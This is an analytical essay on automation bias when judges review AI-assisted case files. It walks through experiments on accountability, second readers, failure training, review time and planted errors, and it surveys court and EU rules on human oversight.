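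Making people accountable doesn't always improve their decisions. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect, perhaps because the pilots already felt answerable. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people often try harder when they are accountable, but sometimes decide worse because they anticipate what a third party wants. The bail judges who became more willing to detain people just before an election may be an example.

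The job-applicant experiment tested a reminder like one a court might give its judges. One group received only basic information about the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

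| | Basic information | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking, but the only statistically significant difference in the table was in detail pages for the first job. Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on checking. Neither message significantly improved people's choices, but the task was so easy that they had little room to improve. People who read the warning still rated their own decisions more highly than people who received only basic information.

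The people told of their responsibility agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt legally responsible, but the logs showed no significant increase in checking. So if a court gave its judges such a reminder and then surveyed them, they might report checking more carefully even though their behaviour had hardly changed.

Courts often try to make judges answerable by requiring them to give reasons when they override a recommendation. But this makes agreeing easier than overriding. A judge who has four minutes for a file and needs two of them to justify an override has a strong incentive not to look for grounds for one.

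Software can create the same incentive. In Catalonia, prison officials use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on its two buttons, one to confirm the tool's assessment and one to modify it. They report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. The buttons do little to encourage officials to reconsider, but they may not be the cause of the agreement, since officials could agree for many other reasons.

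The remedy is to make agreeing with the AI take as much work as disagreeing. Either way, the judge should name the page that settles each important question and explain in her own sentence what it proves. If that takes two minutes and the court can't spare the time for every file, it could require this for only one file in five, picked at random after she has decided. This would take an average of 24 seconds a file, and she wouldn't know in advance which decisions she would have to explain.

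A judge's reasons suggest that she is explaining the AI assistant's decision rather than her own if they copy its wording or cite pages that, according to the log, she never opened.

### Would a second reader help?

Adding a second reader may not catch more errors, because it also gives the judge another person to share responsibility with. In the flight simulation, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many false instructions as the students who worked alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not give the monitor their full attention, but a busy court clerk's attention would be divided too.

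Whether a second reader helps may depend on what that person can see. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Neither inspector slacked, and together they found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people who each find 40% independently should together find 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so the pairs did at least as well as expected.

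In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people who inspected first. The marks were accurate for the first three-quarters of the session and then disappeared, as if the colleague had stopped noticing anything. In that last part, the second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine letters, not significantly fewer than the 3.2 found by people working alone. But because the first inspector had marked nothing, the two inspections together caught only about as many letters as one person would have.

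Cymek reports that pairs in this experiment still found 67% of the letters in the last part. But that figure combines the second inspectors' results with those of real first inspectors whose marks the second inspectors never saw. The pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as one person did, and neither experiment tested whether one person given twice the time would do as well.

Checking documents is closer to a judge's work. Cymek describes an experiment in which people reviewed a document that someone else had checked. When the first checker was highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable. A judge with an excellent clerk may therefore be more likely to sign without reading.

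A court that has the staff for second readers should give them the file without the judge's decision, the clerk's notes or the assistant's verdict. They could read a random sample of files and those where a mistake would be hardest to undo. If second readers almost never disagree with the judge and take far less time, they are probably not reading independently.

### Step 5: Let judges see the assistant fail

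Warning people that a machine can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students on the simulated space capsule that Manzey also used in later experiments. They warned all the students that the automated aid could fail. For about half of the students, it did fail in training, giving no alarm for two faults out of ten, and the experimenters made sure that these students knew it.

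In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. This fault was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only heard the warning, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, both groups did well, presumably because the warned students had now experienced a failure too. Each group had only about a dozen students, but the difference at the first miss was too large to be explained by chance.

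The training did not help students reject wrong advice. The last diagnosis was false, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information that proved it wrong.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look harder for faults when the aid gave no warning. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. Judges therefore need practice with every kind of failure that matters, including a missing warning, a misread document, an invented case and a summary that leaves out the decisive page.

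Explaining automation bias may help people follow less wrong advice. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told a second that they *must* verify the monitor's instructions, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 in the first group. Neither the order to verify nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction helped significantly. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

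Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even the best-informed of Skitka's participants obeyed more than two in every six false instructions.

If judges catch the kinds of error they practised on but miss others, their training was too narrow. If they do well in the week after training but badly two months later, they need regular practice.

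### Step 6: Allow enough time for each file

These steps take more than four minutes. Suppose forty of the sixty pages in an eviction file are bank statements and the other twenty are letters, receipts and forms. The assistant can add up the statements, and the judge can check a few entries. She reads the other twenty pages herself, which takes about seven minutes at twenty seconds a page. Recording provisional answers, checking the arrears, reading the assistant's analysis and giving reasons might take seven more. At fourteen minutes a file, the morning's forty files would take 9 hours and 20 minutes instead of 2 hours and 40 minutes.

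The court could spread the files over more days or more judges. If it can't, it may have the judge review a few files properly and skim the rest. If she spent three minutes on each file she skimmed, she would have time in a morning to review three of the 40 files fully. If the court chose those three at random, a file with a hidden defect would have a 7.5% chance of a full review. The software would in effect decide the other 37, and the court should say so openly instead of using her signature to imply that she decided them.

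Tests are needed to find out how much review time is enough. In the job-applicant experiment, people who spent longer on the detailed screens and opened more pages chose better applicants, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. But careful people may both read more and choose better, so giving a careless person more time might not have the same effect.

Visible time targets may also encourage people to stop too soon. Cymek's participants could search for as long as they liked, but the frame around each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. On average they finished before the frame turned pink. In the first experiment, people working alone uncovered nearly 90% of each image and still missed most of the letters. Every group saw the coloured frame, so its effect is unknown.

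A court could give judges test files under several time limits and choose the shortest one after which extra time doesn't help them catch more errors. It should repeat the test at the end of a long list, because judges may read faster and miss more errors as the morning goes on, and the average time per file would not show this.

### Step 7: Plant errors and tell judges what they missed

A court can plant errors in files to measure how well the other steps work, and this may also keep judges alert. Cymek notes that people who rarely find anything tend to miss the few targets that appear, and that airports therefore insert fake images of threats into baggage scans. If the eviction software makes an error in one file in 200 and the court plants an error in one file in 40, about one file in 33 will contain an error.

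Kupfer and colleagues suggest telling people about the planted errors they missed. A judge should be told the same day and shown the page that would have revealed the mistake. Without this feedback, she could miss every planted error and conclude that the assistant makes no mistakes.

One planted error a morning gives about 200 tests a year for each judge. If she catches half of them, the court knows her true catch rate to within about seven percentage points. After a month of twenty tests, the margin is about 22 points, so a monthly ranking of judges would mostly reflect chance. The judges' combined results become useful sooner. If most judges miss citations that don't support the point, the court should change how the assistant presents its sources. If most miss legal guardians, it should add a question about guardians to the judge's form.

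Tests with planted errors can overstate how well judges catch real ones. If judges catch nearly every planted error while appeals and independent second readings keep finding others they missed, either the judges have learned to recognise the tests or the auditors are planting errors unlike the real ones.

### One file from start to signature

Suppose the court has adopted these steps and the judge opens the file of the tenant with dementia. The assistant has produced a table of arrears in which each figure links to a bank statement. The screen shows three questions: whether the tenant owes rent, whether she received notice in time, and whether anything else in the file affects the decision. It doesn't yet show the assistant's answers.

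The judge spends seven minutes on the letters, receipts and forms. On page 12 she finds the landlord's proof of posting. On page 23 she finds the letter from the care home, which names the tenant's guardian, and she notices that nobody has told the guardian about the case. The assistant does not check for this, so it would not have warned her if she had skipped the letter. She also looks at page 40 but misses that the envelope came back unopened.

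She then checks three entries in the table of arrears against the bank statements, and they are correct. After nine minutes she records her provisional answers: the tenant owes rent, the tenant received notice (page 12), and the guardian doesn't know about the case (page 23).

Now the assistant's answers appear. Like the judge, the assistant has concluded that the tenant owes rent and received notice, also citing page 12, and it has found nothing unusual. Both have made the same mistake about the notice, so a court that asked for reasons only when they disagreed would not have made her reconsider it.

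The assistant has to give the best argument for the tenant below its answers. It points out that page 12 proves only that the landlord posted the notice, and that it has found no proof of delivery. The judge rereads page 12 and confirms this. She searches the file for a delivery receipt, comes back to the envelope on page 40, and this time reads the stamp showing that the post office returned it.

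She changes her answer about notice and records that the document on page 40 changed her mind. In her reasons she writes, "The landlord posted the notice, but it came back unopened. The tenant has a guardian, who has not heard about this case." She refuses the application and directs the court's staff to send the decision to the guardian. She signs the order fourteen minutes after opening the file.

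## What the rules ask of judges, and whether they secure more than nominal review

The judge in that example followed a procedure that her court had adopted by choice. Litigants can count on such a review only if a rule requires it and somebody can find out when a judge skips it. Most existing rules require less. They state that judges remain responsible, and some add that users should know about automation bias or that judges should not use AI for certain tasks. A few call for disclosure or audits.

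### Telling judges that they are responsible

Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material that goes out in their name, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Quebec's courts told their judges in 2026 that "no error can be attributed to the tool used," as translated in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

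These statements address diffusion of responsibility because they make clear that a judge cannot share the blame with the software. But in the job-applicant experiment, people who read that they were legally responsible did not check significantly more. It is also unclear how a judge could break such a rule, since she is responsible for her order whether she read sixty pages or none.

The English guidance adds a more demanding rule, that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A judge who signs an eviction order because the screen displays "legal requirements met", without reading the documents, breaks that rule even if the order is correct. The rule applies whether she overrated the software, felt less responsible or was tired.

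However, the guidance also lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, and a judge with four minutes could easily forget the duty and remember only that AI summaries are allowed.

Outsiders would also struggle to notice if a judge's review were only nominal. Judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so a tenant may never learn that software processed her file, or whether the judge read it too. The government leaves the matter to the courts. When asked in the House of Lords what safeguards existed, a minister replied that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies (Ministry of Justice, *Courts*, 2025).

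The guidance does not mention automation bias or overestimation, though it warns that wrong answers from AI are "not infrequent". It advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. That reason is getting weaker, as GPT-5's results in Posner and Saran's car-accident case suggest, and the guidance gives a judge who finds a model's analysis convincing no other reason not to rely on it. The difficulty of checking the analysis would have been a more lasting reason.

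### A duty to make people aware of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61 gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as reasons for including them.

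The eviction software would probably count as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims, which it considers too close to the decision to qualify for any exception. A judge's signature would not change that, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Otherwise a supplier could escape the duties by adding a nominal reviewer.

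Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to deliver a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay alert to the risk that they will trust the system's output automatically or too much (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Article 14 addresses overestimation of the machine, and perhaps the wish to save effort, but not the feeling that the machine shares the responsibility. It also places no duty on the judge, so a judge who knows about automation bias and still signs without reading has not broken it.

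The supplier can control what appears on the screen, but the court decides whether a judge has forty files to get through in a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier think this division of duties does not fit the causes of automation bias well. They argue that courts should share the duty, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

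Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a supplier cannot meet the duty just by adding a notice to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also warn that a supplier anxious to comply could make its system express doubt about everything, which would encourage judges to reject correct advice. This would protect the supplier from a fine but harm litigants by causing more errors.

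A breach would be hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine what overseers were told and check time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

They also note that nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been, since only another legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision was correct. This is a serious problem when a case turns on a witness's credibility or the right length of a sentence. But other facts can be checked directly, such as whether an envelope came back unopened or whether a cited case exists. Regulators could test a court's review on errors about such facts without settling what makes a judgment correct in general.

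*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works, and regulators may choose the cheaper ones. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that the supplier wrote a warning about automation bias. But in Skitka's experiment with pairs, teaching people about omission errors did not reduce the number of events they missed, so a regulator who wants to know whether the warning works has to measure what people catch.

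### When the European duties begin

None of these duties applies to judicial systems yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late.

The duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a court counts as a public authority and installs its eviction software in November 2027, tenants could wait almost three years for the protection of Article 14.

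The same amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), deals more directly with nominal review. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice focused on whether the decision to approve or refuse a loan rested decisively on the automated score, even though a person formally made that decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could be automated in this sense even if everyone had complied with Article 14.

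If that reasoning applied to the eviction court, someone would have to ask what decided the case, even though a judge had signed the decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made a decision. The GDPR also allows exceptions, for example where national law authorises automated decisions with safeguards. The regulation bars data protection authorities from supervising courts in their judicial work, so a tenant would probably have to raise the point on appeal.

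### Keeping AI away from the decision

In August 2026, all levels of court in Quebec adopted the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, assess evidence, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. Judges may consider using it for secondary tasks, such as building a chronology from facts they have already identified, finding information in a specified document, or producing a strictly descriptive summary.

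Keeping AI out of a task avoids both effects. A judge who never asks software whether a tenant received notice cannot overrate its answer or feel that it shares her decision. She also doesn't have to make herself disregard an answer she has already seen.

Quebec's courts allow AI to help report what a document contains, but not to choose what is relevant. This distinction is weak for descriptive summaries, because a summary has to leave things out, and leaving something out involves a judgment that it matters less. If a tool reduces sixty pages to one and omits the post office's stamp on an envelope sent to a tenant, the omission in effect settles whether the tenant received notice.

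To guard against this, the guidelines require judges to verify all generated content against the source, and they acknowledge that checking may cancel out the time saved. They also tell judges not to give AI tools confidential or identifying information, or notes on a current case. Taken literally, this restriction leaves few real files that a judge could ask a tool to summarise.

The most useful idea is a question in an annexed checklist about whether the judge formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This addresses what the guidelines call cognitive anchoring, the pull of an answer one has already seen. A dated note written before the AI's output would also give an auditor evidence that the judge did some of the work herself. But the courts made the checklist optional and stated that it has no normative value.

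The courts' announcement confirms that the guidelines as a whole are recommendations (Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026)). They provide for no penalties or audits. A litigant might discover that a judge had ignored them if the judgment cited a nonexistent case, but probably not if the AI had written the judgment well.

Brazil has gone further by regulating which systems its courts may use. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani chatbot, describes rules that ban some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and require safeguards for others. Ferrari is a Brazilian judge who served on the working group for the rules on generative AI. A ban on a type of system is easier to enforce than a ban on asking a chatbot certain questions, because officials can inspect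 what a court has installed. But inspection doesn't show how carefully judges review the output of permitted systems.

### Warnings and independent reasons

American courts faced a similar problem with risk scores before language models arrived. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS score at sentencing. Eric Loomis, whom the tool had rated high-risk, argued that he could not challenge the score because its maker kept the formula secret.

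The court allowed the score on two main conditions. Reports containing it had to carry written warnings, for example that the formula was secret, that the score described groups of offenders and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classified minority offenders. The score could not determine the sentence, so judges had to give independent reasons for it.

The warnings address overestimation, and the requirement for independent reasons addresses deference. Readers of the decision can see whether the judge gave independent reasons, but they can't tell whether the judge based the sentence on those reasons or found them after looking at the score. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this.

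The judge may well have been right, but the bystander experiment and Posner and Saran's study of federal judges suggest that people are bad at reporting what influenced them. A judge could therefore break the rule in *Loomis* without knowing it, and an appeal court would not know from reading her reasons.

### American proposals in late 2026

The rules for language models in American courts remain unsettled. In July 2025 the office that administers the federal courts issued interim guidance advising judges and staff to verify AI output and cautioning them against delegating core judicial functions to it. The attempt to write formal rules has stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the attempt. Since the burden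 would fall on litigators, those rules might have done little to change how judges review files.

New York's state courts have an interim policy on AI, and a bill from state senator Michelle Hinchey would add a penalty. Under the bill, a judge who knowingly or recklessly included, relied on or adopted invented legal authority would commit misconduct. Using AI would not in itself be misconduct, so the Post Journal's headline, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026), is misleading. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider how many authorities were invented, whether they affected the result and what training or verification procedures applied.

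The bill addresses diffusion of responsibility by imposing a personal consequence on a judge who signs carelessly. Whether a judge has adopted an invented case is also unusually easy to check, although recklessness is harder to prove. But the bill covers only one type of error, reliance on invented authority. It does not cover a judge who signs without noticing a returned envelope, however little she read.

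### Disclosure and audit

Disclosure would let a litigant know that software had contributed to a decision, which might prompt her to check the decision, but she still would not know how closely the judge had checked the software's output. Judges who expect criticism for using AI also have a reason not to disclose it, and without records nobody could show that they had used it.

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has issued guidelines for courts and tribunals, with separate advice for court organisations and individual judges. The guidelines call for human oversight and for AI systems that people can audit. Audits could address overestimation by giving a court reliable figures on a tool's errors. An audit of the eviction software would show that it misses legal guardians, but the court would also have to audit the judge's review to learn whether she would notice a guardian it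 missed. The guidelines are not binding, so nobody can use them to force a court to carry out either audit.

The table shows how each rule would apply if the judge signed the eviction order against the tenant with dementia after forty seconds, having read only the line on the screen. It treats each rule as if it covered her court and were already in force.

| Rule | What it mainly addresses | Has anyone broken it? | Who could tell? |
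|---|---|---|---|
| English guidance: read the documents | Low scrutiny, whatever the cause | Yes, the judge | Someone with a log of the pages she opened |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overestimation | Not if the supplier effectively enabled awareness | A regulator who tests overseers as well as manuals |
| Quebec guidelines | Both effects | The judge has ignored a recommendation | Someone with a log |
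| UNESCO guidelines | Overestimation | Perhaps the court, if nobody can audit the software | An auditor |
| *Loomis*, extended to evictions | Overestimation and deference | Yes, unless she gives independent reasons | An appeal court, but only from what she wrote |
| New York bill | Diffusion of responsibility | No, if the order cites no invented authority | Anyone who looks up the citations |

The English rule best fits her conduct, and a breach of it leaves no trace outside the court's computers. An appeal is unlikely to reveal a breach, because nobody has told the tenant's guardian about the case.

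### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight is a flawed approach. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies. He argues that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people cannot do reliably. He also argues that the false assurance of human correction makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools without fixing them or justifying their use.

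Much of the evidence supports the first objection. In the mid-Atlantic city, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were supposed to correct. But the Los Angeles law students, who had a checklist and ten minutes per file, caught most of the serious defects, so people can sometimes catch errors if they have the right tools and enough time. The objection applies most strongly to rules that rely on judges to catch errors without requiring any test of whether they do.

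Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then review the proposal. The eviction court would have to produce a catch rate before switching the software on. A four-minute limit would also count against the court, whereas now it mostly counts against the judge.

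Otherwise, the result can be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. This protects the system and those who built it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A judge with four minutes for each file is in a similar position, and a rule that no error can be attributed to the tool seems to confirm it. But unlike most operators, a judge can refuse to sign, and her office usually protects her from being sued. Observers also do not always blame the nearest human. Liu and Li's readers held the reviewer less responsible as the AI did more. In the two American rulings that litigants had to correct, the judges pointed to a clerk and an intern. Clerks and interns may be at greater risk of being blamed than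 judges, because they have less power over the arrangements and less protection.

### Reassured by a brief review

Green's second objection now has experimental support. Chen and colleagues found that giving a human the final say removed the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and judges, even when that human gave the case minimal scrutiny.

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. This matters because participants told only that a judge was involved might have assumed she was careful. Chen and colleagues find that people are insensitive to how intensive the review is, and warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

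Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The reason is unclear, and a survey cited by Ferrari and colleagues makes it harder to identify. In that survey, Black participants rated courts that used AI as more legitimate and procedurally fair than White and Hispanic participants did. People who doubt that human judges treat them fairly may have less reason to be reassured by a judge's signature.

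These participants evaluated descriptions of cases, and someone who loses her home after a forty-second review might feel differently. But a brief review seems to produce about as much public confidence as a thorough one, so an overseer cannot use that confidence to tell whether judges are reviewing their files. A court that cares mainly about its reputation also has little incentive to have judges spend the extra ten minutes.

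### The case for a judge who has to answer

The main argument for keeping a named judge, instead of admitting that the software decides, is that she does more than catch errors. Even if human review often fails and mainly reassures the public, she gives the losing party a decision-maker to appeal against, reasons to challenge, and a person whom a disciplinary body can question.

Published reasons can expose nominal review even when nobody witnessed it. In April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because it rested on legal authorities that did not exist. *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Tribune, reports that Judge Martin Sheehan ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate his power to decide. Nobody had to prove what the arbitrator had read or how responsible he had felt, because the citations could be checked.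 If he had announced only the result, there would have been no citations to check.

This protection depends on the errors being visible. As language models invent fewer cases, their drafts will contain fewer mistakes that anyone can expose with a quick search, and a missing document leaves no false citation to find. Appeals are limited too, because the losing party needs the time, money and knowledge to bring one, and people who face default judgments often have none of these.

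A judge can face discipline even if her own litigants never complain, but a commission needs evidence of what she did. An order alone would do little to prove recklessness. A record of her provisional answers and the pages she opened would let the commission distinguish a judge who read page 40 and misunderstood it from one who never opened it.

Such records also carry a risk, because a government that could see how long each judge spent on each file might use that to pressure judges whose decisions it disliked. Judicial independence is therefore a good reason to limit who sees the records, but it does not require courts to go without them. The courts could reduce the risk by keeping the records themselves, publishing catch rates for groups of judges, and releasing an individual's log only to an appeal court or a disciplinary body with a specific complaint.
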